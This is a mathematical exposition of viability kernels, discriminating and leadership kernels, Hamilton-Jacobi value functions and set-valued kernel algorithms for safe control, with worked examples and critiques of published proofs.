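Each player's victory domain is the set of starting states from which that player can force a win. The controller wins if the state avoids the target forever. The opponent's win is defined more strictly, as having a nonanticipative strategy that brings the state a fixed distance inside the target before a fixed time, whatever the controller does. Under Isaacs' condition, with f affine in u and U convex, Cardaliaguet proves that **the controller's victory domain is the discriminating kernel, and the opponent's is the rest of K**. If the state starts in K but outside the kernel, no controller can keep it out of the target against the worst disturbance.

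In the system with velocity 1/2 - (u - d)², whichever player can react to the other's current choice wins from every state in K. Each player's victory domain is defined with that player reacting, so both domains are all of K. Without Isaacs' condition, calling a state "winnable" therefore requires specifying which player reacts.

### What a controller that moves first can promise

Even under Isaacs' condition, a controller that moves first gets a slightly weaker guarantee. Cardaliaguet and Plaskacz show that it can keep the state within any chosen distance ε of S over any chosen finite time. Plaskacz's proof constructs the control in short steps of length τ. If the state is in S at the start of a step, the controller can use any control. If the state is outside S, the controller takes the normal from the nearest point of S to the state and uses the control that passes the leadership test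 for that normal. For dynamics with bounded speed, each step adds an error of order τ² to the squared distance from S. There are about T/τ steps up to time T, so the total error is of order τ, which the controller can make arbitrarily small by shortening the steps.

The words "finite time" matter because a controller that moves first can sometimes postpone the exit for as long as it likes without being able to prevent it. This happens when the velocity is again x + u + d but both |u| and |d| can go up to 1/2. The set {0} is now both the discriminating and the leadership kernel. A controller that sees d can keep the state at zero forever by playing u = -d. If the controller moves first, the opponent can look at its first values and play d = 1/2 from then on if they are above -1/2, and d = -1/2 otherwise. In both cases the state leaves zero and the unstable dynamics carry it further out. With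 the constant control u = -1/2 + η, the state follows η(e^t - 1) and reaches 1 at about t = 6.9 for η = 0.001, or t = 13.8 for η = 0.000001.

The set {0} passes the leadership test because the test checks one normal at a time. It requires u = -1/2 for the normal +1 and u = +1/2 for the normal -1, and no single control satisfies both. In *Qualitative Differential Games*, Aubin (1988) had earlier defined a stricter notion, a "pure" control, which must keep the velocity tangent to the set for every action of the other player. No control can do this at {0}, because u + d would have to equal 0 for every d. A smooth edge has only one outward direction at each point, so the two requirements agree there.

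A margin removes the difficulty. With |d| ≤ 0.1, the control -1/2 at x = 0.3 gives a velocity of at most -0.1, whatever the disturbance. A controller that commits to its control before the disturbance is chosen can therefore keep the state in [-0.3, 0.3] forever, without leaving it even slightly.

### Opponents that are too smooth

The outcome also depends on which strategies the opponent may use. Cardaliaguet (1994), in *A Differential Game with Two Players and One Target*, restricts the opponent to feedback laws d(t, x) that vary continuously with the state. The constraint is a strip, |x| ≤ 1, and a second coordinate tracks time. The controller has more influence on x than the disturbance at first, but less later, when the motion also becomes unstable.

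An opponent who can choose its action late in the game can always drive the state out of the strip, by pushing constantly to the left if x is below 1/2 and to the right if x is above 1/2. The discriminating kernel is therefore empty. But if the opponent has to fix a continuous law before the game starts, then for every such law there is at least one position, at the moment when the balance reverses, from which the controller can stay in the strip forever. A controller that knows the law can steer to that position while it is still the stronger player. From some starting states, this works against every continuous law.

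The controller can win from those states only if it knows the opponent's future behaviour. Without this knowledge, neither player has a guaranteed win there. Cardaliaguet concludes that continuous feedback cannot approximate the discontinuous strategies that would decide the outcome. A neural network that plays the disturbance in a simulation usually gives a continuous output, so it has the same limitation. A controller that has adapted to one such network may survive from states that are unsafe against a disturbance that can switch abruptly.

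### The boundary as a one-way barrier

Where the boundary of the discriminating kernel is smooth and lies in the interior of K, its outward normal n satisfies Isaacs' equation:

sup over d of inf over u of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ = 0.

The value must be zero. It cannot be positive, because the kernel passes the test. If it were negative, the controller could steer some states just outside the boundary into the kernel, so those states would already have belonged to it.

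Isaacs called a surface of this kind semipermeable, meaning that each player can stop the state from crossing it in one direction. In the braking example, the product on the curved edge is v + 2v(u + d). If the controller brakes fully, the product is v(2d - 1), which is never positive, so the state cannot cross outwards. If the opponent plays d = 0.5, the product is 2v(1 + u), which is never negative, so the state cannot cross inwards. When both play their best, the vehicle follows the curve and stops exactly at the wall. If the controller brakes fully against a weaker disturbance, the vehicle moves into the interior of the kernel. If it brakes too weakly against the worst disturbance, the vehicle leaves the kernel for good. *Optimal Strategies for Guarding a Compact and Convex Target Set* (2021) has the same kind of boundary between positions that lead to an intruder's capture and those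 that lead to a successful attack.

The straight part of the braking set's edge, where p = 1 and v < 0, lies on the edge of K, where Isaacs' equation need not hold. It is not a barrier of this kind, because the product there equals v, which is negative, and the vehicle moves inwards under any control.

The classical way to find a kernel starts from such a boundary. It finds the point where the inward-facing part of K's edge ends, here (1, 0), and traces the optimal motion backwards from there. With u = -1 and d = 0.5, the vehicle decelerates at 0.5, so s time units earlier its speed was s/2 and its position was 1 - s²/4. These points lie on the curve p = 1 - v², which joins the straight edge smoothly. *Captivity-Escape Games as a Means for Safety in Online Motion Generation* (2025) uses this construction to enclose a region in which the state can always be kept.

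Cardaliaguet and colleagues object that the method assumes the boundary consists of optimal trajectories, and still requires a check afterwards that the enclosed set is the victory set. Their own algorithms work on sets and need no trajectories. They apply one to a variant of the homicidal chauffeur game, in which a fast car with limited steering chases a nimble pedestrian. The computed kernel touches the target for one value of a parameter and stays clear of it for another. Kernel boundaries also often have corners, where Isaacs' equation makes no direct sense. Cardaliaguet proves that a weaker form of the barrier property still holds. From a boundary point inside K, the opponent can keep the state as close as desired to the boundary for some positive length of time, even when the controller uses a winning strategy.

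### One name for different sets

Authors use "discriminating" for opposite orders of play, and their letters add to the confusion.

| Work | Input that keeps the state in K | Opposing input | Who reacts in the "discriminating" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardaliaguet and colleagues | v | u | The controller |
| Aubin | u | v | The controller |
| Plaskacz | y | z | The controller |
| Mitchell | u | v | The disturbance |

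Plaskacz also swaps the letters between the discriminating and leadership cases, so that z becomes the input that keeps the state in the set. Hochart calls either kind of set a "dominion" and requires only that a player can keep the state approximately inside it.

Mitchell's text makes clear that the controller observes the state and that the disturbance has the advantage of choosing last, so the set is a leadership kernel in the terminology used here. The formula, however, requires a control signal u(·) such that, for all disturbance signals v(·), the trajectory stays in K. Read literally, this means one signal, fixed in advance, for every possible disturbance. In the example with velocity x + u + d and |d| ≤ 0.1, the infinite-horizon set would then be empty, although the controller can hold [-0.4, 0.4]. Under the same control signal, the constant disturbances +0.1 and -0.1 produce trajectories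 that are 0.2(e^t - 1) apart, which exceeds 2, the width of K, after 2.4 time units.

Mitchell defends the choice as a conservative bound on any disturbance that could physically occur, and expects it to make a difference only in artificial examples. Anyone using a published kernel still needs to know whether the control may depend on the measured state and which input is chosen last. If the control is chosen last, Isaacs' condition determines whether the result also applies to a controller that cannot measure the disturbance.

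Discrete-time models need a separate check because the order of moves can matter even when the disturbance is additive. Suppose a digital controller moves the state from x to x + 0.1(x + u + d) at each step, with |u| ≤ 1/2 and |d| ≤ 0.1, and K is the interval [-0.005, 0.005]. A controller that sees d first can choose u = -x - d and keep the state at x. If the controller must choose u before seeing d, the possible next states span a length of 0.02, twice the width of K, so it can't guarantee that any state in K will stay there. In continuous time, the whole interval passes both tests. A real digital controller holds its output between samples, so it has to commit before it sees the disturbance.

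## Why is the kernel a zero sublevel set of a Hamilton-Jacobi value function?

A trajectory stays in K until time T exactly when the largest value of g along it is at most zero. A controller that minimizes this largest value therefore keeps the state in K whenever any controller can. The smallest achievable value, called the value function, solves a partial differential equation, which links viability kernels to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) traces the theory of reachability back to viability theory and describes level sets of such functions as the usual representation of reachable, viable and invariant sets. Over a finite horizon, the viability kernel equals the zero sublevel set of the value function, except possibly on the boundary. Over an infinite horizon, the equation has many solutions, and the safe set one obtains depends on how one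 solves it.

### The two inclusions

Leave the disturbance out at first. Over a horizon T, the value function is

V(x, T) = the infimum over control signals of the maximum of g(x(t)) for t from 0 to T.

Viab(K, T), the set of states that can stay in K until time T, equals the set where V(x, T) ≤ 0.

The inclusion of Viab(K, T) in the zero sublevel set of V(·, T) is immediate. If x is in Viab(K, T), some control keeps g at or below zero until T. Since V(x, T) is an infimum over all controls, it cannot exceed the value for this control, so V(x, T) ≤ 0.

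For the other inclusion, suppose that V(x, T) ≤ 0. If V is negative, some control achieves a negative maximum, and its trajectory stays in K. If V is zero, the definition guarantees only a sequence of controls whose maxima tend to zero, and each of their trajectories may leave K slightly. The proof therefore needs an optimal trajectory, one that attains the infimum. Under the hypotheses of the viability theorem, a subsequence of the trajectories converges to another trajectory of the same system, and because g is continuous, its maximum along this limit is at most zero.

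This step can fail when the velocity sets are not convex. In the earlier example with K = {0} and velocities -1 and +1, zigzag trajectories can stay arbitrarily close to 0, so V(0, T) = 0 for g(x) = |x| and the zero sublevel set is {0}. But no trajectory stays at 0, so the kernel is empty.

Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games*, do not address this point. They study a more general problem, in which the controller must also bring the state into a target at time T. This reduces to the kernel problem when the target is K itself. Their proof goes directly from "the infimum is at most zero" to "some strategy achieves a value of at most zero". They assume that the set of controls is compact but not that the velocity sets are convex, so the zigzag system (with |x| capped to keep g bounded) satisfies their assumptions but is a counterexample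 to their proposition. The error affects only states where V is exactly zero.

The invariance kernel has a value function too. Let W(x, T) be the supremum, over all control signals, of the same maximum. In the running example, with velocity x + u, |u| ≤ 1/2 and g(x) = |x| - 1, the most harmful control pushes outwards, so

W(x, T) = (|x| + 1/2)e^T - 3/2.

At T = 0.5 this value is at most zero for |x| up to about 0.41, which agrees with the interval found in the first section. This argument doesn't need an optimal trajectory, because a supremum of at most zero already bounds every trajectory. An optimal trajectory is needed when the constraint set is open.

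| Requirement until time T | Closed set, g ≤ 0 | Open set, g < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Some control keeps the state inside | V ≤ 0, if an optimal trajectory exists | V < 0 |
| Every control keeps the state inside | W ≤ 0 | W < 0, if a worst trajectory exists |

### The equation that V solves

Split the horizon after a short time s. The worst value of g occurs either during the first s time units or later, so

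V(x, T) = inf over controls of max{ max of g(x(t)) for t in [0, s], V(x(s), T - s) }.

If V(x, T) is greater than g(x), the worst moment still lies ahead, and for small s only the second term counts. Subtracting V(x, T) from both sides, dividing by s and letting s shrink gives

-∂V/∂T + min over u of ⟨∇V, f(x, u)⟩ = 0.

If V(x, T) equals g(x), no later moment under the best control is worse than the present one. The left-hand side then only has to be at most zero, which means that some control keeps the remaining value from rising. A single line covers both cases:

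**max{ g(x) - V, -∂V/∂T + min over u of ⟨∇V, f(x, u)⟩ } = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x).**

This variational inequality for V contains the same inner product as the velocity test for viable sets, with ∇V in place of the normal n. Where V no longer changes with T, the second term implies that some control gives ⟨∇V, f(x, u)⟩ ≤ 0. Since ∇V is an outward normal to the set where V ≤ 0, that set passes the velocity test.

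In the running example, a state with |x| ≤ 1/2 can stay where it is, so V = |x| - 1. For |x| > 1/2, full inward control gives

V(x, T) = (|x| - 1/2)e^T - 1/2.

For x > 1/2, the slope of V is e^T and the smallest velocity is x - 1/2. Their product, (x - 1/2)e^T, equals ∂V/∂T, so the second term is zero. For 0 < x < 1/2, V equals g and the second term is x - 1/2, which is negative, as the inequality allows.

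This V has kinks at 0 and ±1/2, where it has no derivative. A viscosity solution can have kinks because its definition replaces the missing derivative with the derivatives of smooth functions that touch the solution at that point. The left-hand side of the equation must be at least zero for every smooth function that touches V from above, and at most zero for every one that touches V from below.

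A function can satisfy the equation wherever it is differentiable and still not be the value function. Suppose that a disturbance alone moves the state, at any speed up to 1, and that g is -1/2 everywhere. No trajectory can violate the constraint, so V = -1/2. But the function -1/2 + max(0, T - |x|) has the same starting values and also satisfies the equation wherever it is differentiable. If it were the value function, every state with |x| < T - 1/2 would be unsafe. It fails the viscosity test at its ridge, x = 0, because the smooth function -1/2 + T touches it from above there and makes the left-hand side of the equation negative.

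When there is a disturbance that the controller can react to, "min over u" becomes "sup over d of inf over u". Margellos and Lygeros prove that V is then bounded and Lipschitz continuous (it changes at most in proportion to the change in state and time), and that it is the only viscosity solution. To combine separate responses to single disturbance values into one strategy, they cover the compact set of disturbances with finitely many small balls and assign to each ball a control that works for every value in it. At each instant the strategy applies the control assigned to the ball that contains the current disturbance, so it does not depend on future disturbances.

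V also gives a rule for choosing controls, which Choi, Lee and colleagues describe in *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021). In the sign convention used here, where V exceeds g, the controller minimises the rate at which V rises. Where V equals g, it may use any control that keeps V from rising. At x = 0.3 in the running example, V equals g, so the rule forbids outward motion and requires u ≤ -0.3, whereas the kernel's regulation map allows every control there. Choi and colleagues note that the rule is often too restrictive for a safety filter, and that the usual remedy is to impose it only when V is close to zero.

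### What Lygeros and Mitchell proved

*On reachability and minimum cost optimal control* (Lygeros, 2004) established the link for systems with a single input. Kitsios and Lygeros restate the result in a 2005 paper on landing a small reusable launch vehicle. The cost is the minimum over the horizon of a function that is nonnegative in K, such as -g. The value function describes the viability kernel if the input maximises this minimum, and the invariance kernel if the input minimises it. These two value functions are V and W, up to sign. Both are viscosity solutions of variants of the standard Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so existing solvers for that equation apply.

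Mitchell and colleagues prove the two-player case differently, starting from the known theory of games whose cost depends only on the final state. An evader could pass through the unsafe set and end in a safe state, and such a cost would not reflect the violation.

Their solution is to give the opponent an additional input, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the velocity. At 1 the system runs normally, and at 0 it freezes. The proof then has three parts:

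1. A trajectory with freezing visits only states that the original trajectory visits, possibly more slowly. The additional input therefore cannot create a violation.
2. If the original trajectory enters the unsafe set, the opponent can freeze it there, so the final state records the violation. The decision to freeze depends only on the past.
3. The game with freezing has a final cost, so the known theory supplies its equation. Optimising over the additional input replaces the Hamiltonian H by the larger of H and 0.

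In the notation used here, the result is

∂V/∂T = max{ 0, H(x, ∇V) }, with V(x, 0) = g(x),

where H(x, ∇V) is the minimum over u of the maximum over d of ⟨∇V, f(x, u, d)⟩. In the running example H is negative for 0 < |x| < 1/2, so V does not change there. For |x| > 1/2, H is positive and V grows as before.

Mitchell and colleagues take the unsafe set to be closed, so the permitted set is open and the safe states have V < 0. The opponent's optimum may now fail to exist, but this is harmless. If the opponent can bring the state arbitrarily close to the unsafe set but never into it, then V = 0 and their formula counts the state as unsafe.

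### Which player reacts, and what happens on the boundary

The order of the two optimisations determines which kernel V describes. With "sup over d of inf over u", the controller reacts to the disturbance, and the zero sublevel set is the finite-horizon discriminating kernel. With "inf over u of sup over d", the disturbance reacts to the controller, and the set is the finite-horizon leadership kernel. The two expressions are equal under Isaacs' condition.

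The two value functions can be far apart, as in the system x' = 1/2 - (u - d)² from the previous section, with K the set of states x ≤ 0 and g(x) = x. If the controller reacts to the disturbance, it can always move the state to the left, so V(x, T) = x and every state in K is safe. If the disturbance reacts instead, it copies the control and the velocity is always 1/2. Then V(x, T) = x + T/2, and the safe states are those with x ≤ -T/2, a set whose boundary moves left without limit as T grows.

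Published formulas do not always match the stated order of play. Kitsios and Lygeros define a discriminating kernel in which the controller reacts, but the control is chosen first in the Hamiltonian they print. This makes no difference for their vehicle, because the wind adds to the velocity and Isaacs' condition holds. Reusing the equation for a system like the one above would give the wrong kernel.

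A disturbance that reacts to the control also makes the optimum harder to attain. Choi and colleagues (2021) require that, against every nonanticipative disturbance strategy, some control signal keep the state in K. They state that optimal signals exist because both input sets are compact and convex. The set {0} from the previous section, with velocity x + u + d and both inputs between -1/2 and 1/2, is a counterexample. The controller can keep the state arbitrarily close to 0 up to any time T, so V(0, T) = 0 for g(x) = |x|, but a reacting disturbance can push the state off 0 at once. The state 0 is therefore in the zero sublevel set of V but does not satisfy the definition.

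Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, define robust control invariance with an arbitrarily small margin. A set S is robustly control invariant if, from each of its states, against every disturbance strategy, and for every ε > 0 and T > 0, some control signal keeps the trajectory within ε of S until time T. The margin matters for a closed set because, at the boundary, the disturbance can respond to the current control and push the state out. They say it is unnecessary for an open set.

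Under this definition {0} is invariant. The margin also removes the need for an optimal control. V(x, T) ≤ 0 means that, for every disturbance strategy and every ε > 0, some control keeps g at or below ε until T. If g is the distance from K for states outside K, this means staying within ε of K, which is how the 2023 paper defines its version of the leadership kernel.

The backward reachable tube of the unsafe set must also be defined with a margin. The 2023 paper describes the largest robustly control invariant subset of K as the complement of this tube, and counts a state as in the tube if the disturbance can force it into the unsafe set within some finite time. Taken literally, this description fails for {0}. The disturbance can force the state out of {0} immediately, so 0 lies in the tube, although {0} is invariant with a margin. However, the disturbance cannot force the state out by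 a fixed distance within a fixed time. If the tube is defined by this stricter condition, which Cardaliaguet uses for the opponent's victory, it is again the complement of the largest invariant subset.

| Work | Who reacts | Permitted set | Safe states, in the notation used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margellos and Lygeros | The controller | Closed | V ≤ 0, if an optimal strategy exists |
| Mitchell and colleagues | The disturbance | Open | V < 0 |
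| Choi and colleagues, 2021 | The disturbance | Closed | V ≤ 0, if an optimal control exists |
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | The disturbance | Closed, with a margin | V ≤ 0 for every T |

These differences concern states on the boundary of the safe set. An engineer who keeps the system a small distance inside the boundary can ignore them, but anyone proving soundness must account for them.

### A value function as a kernel

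The link also works in the other direction: a kernel computation can produce the whole value function. Add a coordinate z that never changes, so z' = 0, and replace the constraint g(x) ≤ 0 by g(x) ≤ z. The pair (x, z) can satisfy the new constraint until T exactly when some trajectory from x keeps g at or below z. If optimal trajectories exist, this means

(x, z) is in the enlarged kernel exactly when V(x, T) ≤ z.

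The enlarged kernel is therefore the epigraph of V, which is the graph of V together with everything above it. Its slice at z = 0 is Viab(K, T). Its slice at z = -0.2 contains the states from which the controller can keep g at or below -0.2, and the slices at positive z show how badly an unsafe state must violate the constraint. According to Mitchell and colleagues, a disadvantage of viability methods is that they provide no information outside the backward reachable set, where the states are still safe. The epigraph's slices at negative z show how large a margin each of these safe states has, but computing the epigraph requires one more dimension.

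A kernel only has to be a closed set, so V may jump or be infinite, as long as it takes the lower value at each jump. The construction needs no derivative there. In the running example with an infinite horizon, the constraint at level z is |x| ≤ 1 + z. The controller can hold this whole interval for z between -1 and -1/2, but only [-1/2, 1/2] for larger z, so V equals |x| - 1 up to |x| = 1/2 and is infinite beyond.

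Jumps are common when the controller also has a cost to minimise while staying in K. Suppose that it wants to make |x(3)| as small as possible in the running example. From x = 0.5248 it can stay in K, at a cost of about 0.998. From x = 0.5250 no trajectory stays in K until time 3, so the cost is infinite. Altarovici, Bokanowski and Zidani point out that value functions of this kind are discontinuous in general, and that describing them by a Hamilton-Jacobi equation requires assumptions about how the controls can steer the state relative to K. They study the epigraph instead, and describe it by an auxiliary problem without a state constraint. The auxiliary value function is Lipschitz continuous and is the unique viscosity solution of its equation, with no additional assumption. For a final cost, the function

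w(x, z) = inf over controls of max{ final cost - z, max of g(x(t)) }

does this. It is at most zero exactly when some trajectory stays in K at a cost of at most z (again assuming that the infimum is attained).

Plaskacz extends the approach to games whose final cost may be discontinuous. Discriminating and leadership tubes, which are time-varying sets, replace viability and invariance tubes. Plaskacz proves that the game has a value by combining the viability method with more regular approximations of the cost and with stability properties of viscosity solutions.

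### Letting the horizon grow

V(x, T) never falls as T increases, because extending the horizon cannot lower the worst value along a trajectory. It therefore has a limit V∞(x), which may be infinite. V∞(x) ≤ 0 means that V(x, T) ≤ 0 for every T. In that case, without a disturbance and under the hypotheses of the viability theorem, one trajectory from x stays in K until time 1, another until time 2, and so on. A subsequence of these trajectories converges to one that stays in K forever, so the zero sublevel set of V∞ is the infinite-horizon kernel.

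With a reacting disturbance, the result can depend on whether the limit as T → ∞ is taken before or after the optimisation. For the set {0} and the velocity x + u + d, V(0, T) is zero for every T, so the limit is zero. But optimising directly over infinite time gives infinity, because a disturbance that reacts to the first values of the control eventually drives the state arbitrarily far away, whatever the control signal.

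In the running example, the zero level of V is the finite-horizon boundary from the first section, |x| = 1/2 + e^(-T)/2. As T grows, this boundary moves towards the kernel and V becomes steeper.

| Horizon T | Zero level of V | Slope of V beyond 1/2 | V at x = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.684 | 2.7 | -0.47 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 20 | -0.30 |
| 5 | 0.503 | 148 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.50002 | 22,026 | 220 |

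The finite-horizon theorems assume that g is bounded, so we cap it at 1 by setting g(x) = min(|x| - 1, 1). This also caps V at 1. The limit V∞ then equals |x| - 1 for |x| ≤ 1/2 and 1 everywhere else. Each V(·, T) is continuous, but V∞ jumps from -1/2 to 1 at |x| = 1/2.

The usual safety filter, which intervenes when V comes close to zero, fails because of the jump. Suppose the filter uses V(·, 3) and intervenes when V reaches -0.05. That happens at x = 0.522, where no control can keep the state in K forever. A longer horizon does not help. V is at most -1/2 everywhere in the kernel, so any threshold above -1/2 triggers the filter too late. The filter has to respond to the state's distance from the kernel's boundary, or use a threshold no higher than the value of V on that boundary.

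The limit can also be well behaved. For the vehicle braking before a wall, with g = p - 1 and a largest deceleration of 1, the furthest point that the vehicle must reach gives

V∞(p, v) = p + max(v, 0)²/2 - 1.

This function is continuous, and its zero sublevel set is the viability kernel found earlier. A vehicle with speed v > 0 takes time v to stop, so V(·, T) equals V∞ at every speed up to T. If speeds never exceed 2, computing up to T = 2 gives V∞ exactly.

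For a new system, we don't know in advance which kind of convergence to expect. Kitsios and Lygeros split their six-dimensional landing problem into a fast and a slow part. They report that the computed set stopped shrinking after about 6 seconds in the fast part and about 20 seconds in the slow part. From the fast part they conclude that a vehicle outside the set will eventually violate its flight limits, and that a vehicle inside can avoid this with the right controls. Apart from numerical error, the first conclusion holds even without convergence, because a trajectory that starts outside Viab(K, 6) must leave K within 6 seconds. The second holds for unlimited time only if the set has actually stopped shrinking. Since a landing approach ends on its own, a long enough finite horizon may be sufficient for it.

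### One stationary equation, many solutions

Instead of following V through time, one might look for the limit directly. If V no longer depends on T, the variational inequality becomes the stationary equation

max{ g(x) - V, H(x, ∇V) } = 0,

where H(x, ∇V) is again the minimum over u of ⟨∇V, f(x, u)⟩ when there is no disturbance.

In the running example with g capped at 1, the constant function V = 2 solves the equation, because g - V is negative everywhere and the zero gradient makes H zero. The same is true of every constant above the maximum of g. The zero sublevel set of V = 2 is empty, so this solution would make every state unsafe.

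In this example, the only continuous solutions are constants of at least 1. For |x| between 1/2 and 2, V cannot equal g, because no control there can stop g from increasing. So V is greater than g, and the equation forces V to be constant on each of the two intervals. Each constant must be at least 1, since g reaches 1 at |x| = 2. By continuity, V is at least 1 at |x| = 1/2, where g is smaller, and V is constant on [-1/2, 1/2] by the same argument. V∞ has a jump, so a search for a continuous solution cannot find it.

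Wrong solutions can also arise without a jump. For the braking vehicle, V∞ is continuous, but max(V∞, 1/2) also solves the stationary equation. Where V∞ is below 1/2, the new function is constant and greater than g, so both conditions hold. This solution also gives an empty safe set. Choi and colleagues (2023) note that, without a discount on future values, the infinite-horizon value function can be discontinuous and its equation can have several solutions.

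An exact solution can err in only one direction, at least in a system without a disturbance where optimal controls exist. Let v be a function that satisfies the dynamic programming relation with no horizon, so that for every s > 0

v(x) = inf over controls of max{ max of g(x(t)) for t in [0, s], v(x(s)) }.

From a state with v ≤ 0, an optimal control keeps the system in K for a time s and brings it to another state with v ≤ 0. Repeating this keeps the system in K forever. The set where v ≤ 0 is therefore viable, so it lies inside the kernel. This means that the zero sublevel set of a wrong solution may leave out some safe states but contains no unsafe ones.

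This guarantee does not extend to approximate solutions. If the running example is slowed down by a factor of 100, its velocity becomes 0.01(x + u). Inside K, the function g then satisfies the stationary equation with an error of at most 0.005, because under the best control g rises no faster than 0.01(|x| - 1/2). But the zero sublevel set of g is all of K, which is twice the size of the kernel. A program that scores candidates only by their error in the equation would find almost no error in g and none in the constant 2.

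### Where to start the iteration

Starting from g and moving forward in time avoids this ambiguity. Let B_s[v] be the right-hand side of the relation above. Applying B_s to g k times gives V(x, ks). If v₁ ≥ v₂ everywhere, then B_s[v₁] ≥ B_s[v₂] everywhere. Every solution v satisfies v ≥ g and B_s[v] = v, so v(x) ≥ V(x, ks) for every k, and therefore v ≥ V∞. The iteration from g thus rises towards the smallest solution, which has the largest safe set, namely the kernel.

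Suppose the iteration starts from another function v0, perhaps the result of a computation for a similar system. After a time T it gives

inf over controls of max{ max of g(x(t)) for t in [0, T], v0(x(T)) }.

When optimal controls exist, this value is at most zero where the state can stay in K until T and finish in the set where v0 ≤ 0. A starting function below g has no effect, because v0(x(T)) is smaller than g(x(T)), which the maximum already includes. A starting function between g and V∞ also leads to V∞, because its iterates stay between V(x, T) and V∞. A starting function that is too high may not lead to V∞.

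| Starting function in the running example | Accepted at T = 3 | Accepted at T = 5 | Accepted eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | Up to 0.525 | Up to 0.503 | [-1/2, 1/2], from outside |
| g - 5 | Up to 0.525 | Up to 0.503 | [-1/2, 1/2], from outside |
| The constant 2 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| At most zero exactly on [-0.2, 0.2] | Up to 0.485 | Up to 0.498 | All states with \|x\| < 1/2, from inside |

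The iteration in the last row starts from a small set in which the controller can keep the state. It adds the states from which the controller can reach that set in time without leaving K, so every accepted state is safe at every stage. However, it never finds any part of the kernel from which the controller cannot reach the starting set. For example, if K consists of two separate intervals and the starting set lies in one of them, the iteration never accepts a state in the other.

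All of this assumes the variational inequality, in which g appears at every step. The equation of Mitchell and colleagues, ∂V/∂T = max{0, H}, uses g only as the starting value, so a different starting function amounts to a different constraint. If a program for the braking vehicle starts from p - 1.2 instead of p - 1, the variational inequality corrects the mistake. The other equation puts the wall at 1.2 and accepts a vehicle standing at p = 1.1, beyond the real wall. A starting function that is too high also causes a permanent error, because V can never decrease. If the starting function is at most zero only on [-0.2, 0.2], this equation accepts only that interval, however long it runs.

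The starting function matters because the iteration does not shrink errors without a discount factor. For example, the constants 2 and 3 both solve the stationary equation, so they stay 1 apart after any number of rounds. With a discount factor, errors shrink by a fixed ratio each round. Choi and colleagues (2023) prove that every bounded, uniformly continuous starting function then leads to the same limit. However, their theorem concerns the forward problem of finding the states that a system can have reached only by passing through a given initial set.

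## How do set-valued algorithms close in on the kernel from outside?

Set-valued algorithms start with K and repeatedly remove states that cannot stay in it. One family removes a ball around each boundary point that fails the velocity test. The other divides time into small steps and removes each state that has no successor in the current set. With correct error bounds, neither family removes a state of the kernel, so every intermediate set contains the whole kernel, usually along with some states outside it.

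### Removing balls around failing points

Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990) point out in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* that a simpler algorithm usually leaves K unchanged. It deletes only the points that fail the velocity test, takes the closure of the rest and repeats. In the running example, with velocity x + u, |u| ≤ 1/2 and K = [-1, 1], only the end points -1 and 1 fail. Deleting them leaves an open interval whose closure is K again. The same happens whenever K is the closure of its interior, because interior points always pass the test.

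Deleting points can work when K is thin. In one example with four state variables, K is the plane x1 = x2 = 0. The first two equations of motion are x1' = u1 and x2' = x4 + x3u1. Keeping x1 at zero requires u1 = 0, and x2 then stays at zero only if x4 = 0. One round of deletion leaves the line x1 = x2 = x4 = 0, which is the kernel.

In general, the algorithm has to remove a neighbourhood of each failing point. Some neighbourhood of the point is always disjoint from the kernel, because the kernel is closed and does not contain the point. But the kernel is unknown, so the algorithm must determine the neighbourhood's size from K and the dynamics alone.

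Cardaliaguet and colleagues, who extended the method to games, use a ball of radius

a/(M + L).

Here a is the amount by which the test fails, which is the largest value of sup over d of inf over u of ⟨n, f(x, u, d)⟩ among outward normals n of length at most 1. M bounds the speed, and L is the Lipschitz constant, so with the same inputs, the velocities at two states a distance r apart differ by at most Lr.

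When the set is an interval and there is no disturbance, the proof that the ball misses the kernel is easy. Let x be the right end of the current interval and y the right end of the kernel. At x, every control gives an outward velocity of at least a. At y, some control gives a velocity of at most zero, and the same control gives at most L(x - y) at x, so a ≤ L(x - y). The kernel is therefore at least a/L away from x, and the ball, whose radius a/(M + L) is smaller, cannot touch it.

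In the running example, M = 1.5 and L = 1. At x = 1 the test fails by 0.5, so the radius is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and the half-width of the interval falls to 0.8. At x = 0.8 the test fails by 0.3, so the next radius is 0.12. The half-widths are 1, 0.8, 0.68, 0.608 and so on. Each round removes 40 per cent of the excess over 0.5, so the half-widths approach 0.5 but never reach it.

### In the plane the ball can be too large

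For more than one dimension, Cardaliaguet and colleagues argue as follows. Take a failing point x with a unit outward normal n, and let z be the kernel point nearest to x + n. Then x + n - z is a proximal normal to the kernel at z, where the velocity test holds. For the worst disturbance at x, some control therefore gives

⟨x + n - z, f(z, u, d)⟩ ≤ 0, and so ⟨n, f(z, u, d)⟩ ≤ M|x - z|.

The left side of the second inequality is at least a - L|x - z|, because the velocity at z differs from the velocity at x by at most L|x - z|. Together these give |x - z| ≥ a/(M + L).

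That inequality is correct, but z is the kernel point nearest to x + n, and another kernel point may be much nearer to x. The two points coincide on an interval but can differ in the plane, where the ball can then overlap the kernel.

Suppose the state circles the origin with velocity (-x2, x1), and K is the square with corners (±1, ±1). The kernel is the unit disc, since any larger circle leaves the square. Here M = √2 and L = 1. At the edge point (1, -0.5) the velocity is (0.5, 1), so the test fails by 0.5 and the ball's radius is 0.207, but the disc is only 0.118 away. Together, the balls of the first round cut into every circle with a radius between about 0.91 and 1, so the algorithm loses a ring of safe states.

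When K is convex, the argument works with a smaller ball. The angle between n and z - x is at least 90 degrees, so with r = a/(M + L) the distance from x + n to z is at least √(1 + r²). No kernel point is closer to x + n than z, and x is at distance 1 from x + n. By the triangle inequality, the kernel is at least √(1 + r²) - 1 away from x, or roughly r²/2. For the point (1, -0.5) this gives a ball of radius 0.021, which stops well short of the disc.

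The original radius of Frankowska and Quincampoix is also small, and their proof holds in any dimension, for sets that need not be convex. They measure the failure by ε, the distance between the velocity set F(x) and the contingent cone, which equals a on a smooth edge. The proof follows the trajectories:

1. For a short time t, every straight line from x whose velocity is within ε/2 of F(x) stays outside K.
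2. True trajectories from x bend away from such lines only slowly. At time t they are at least εt/4 from K.
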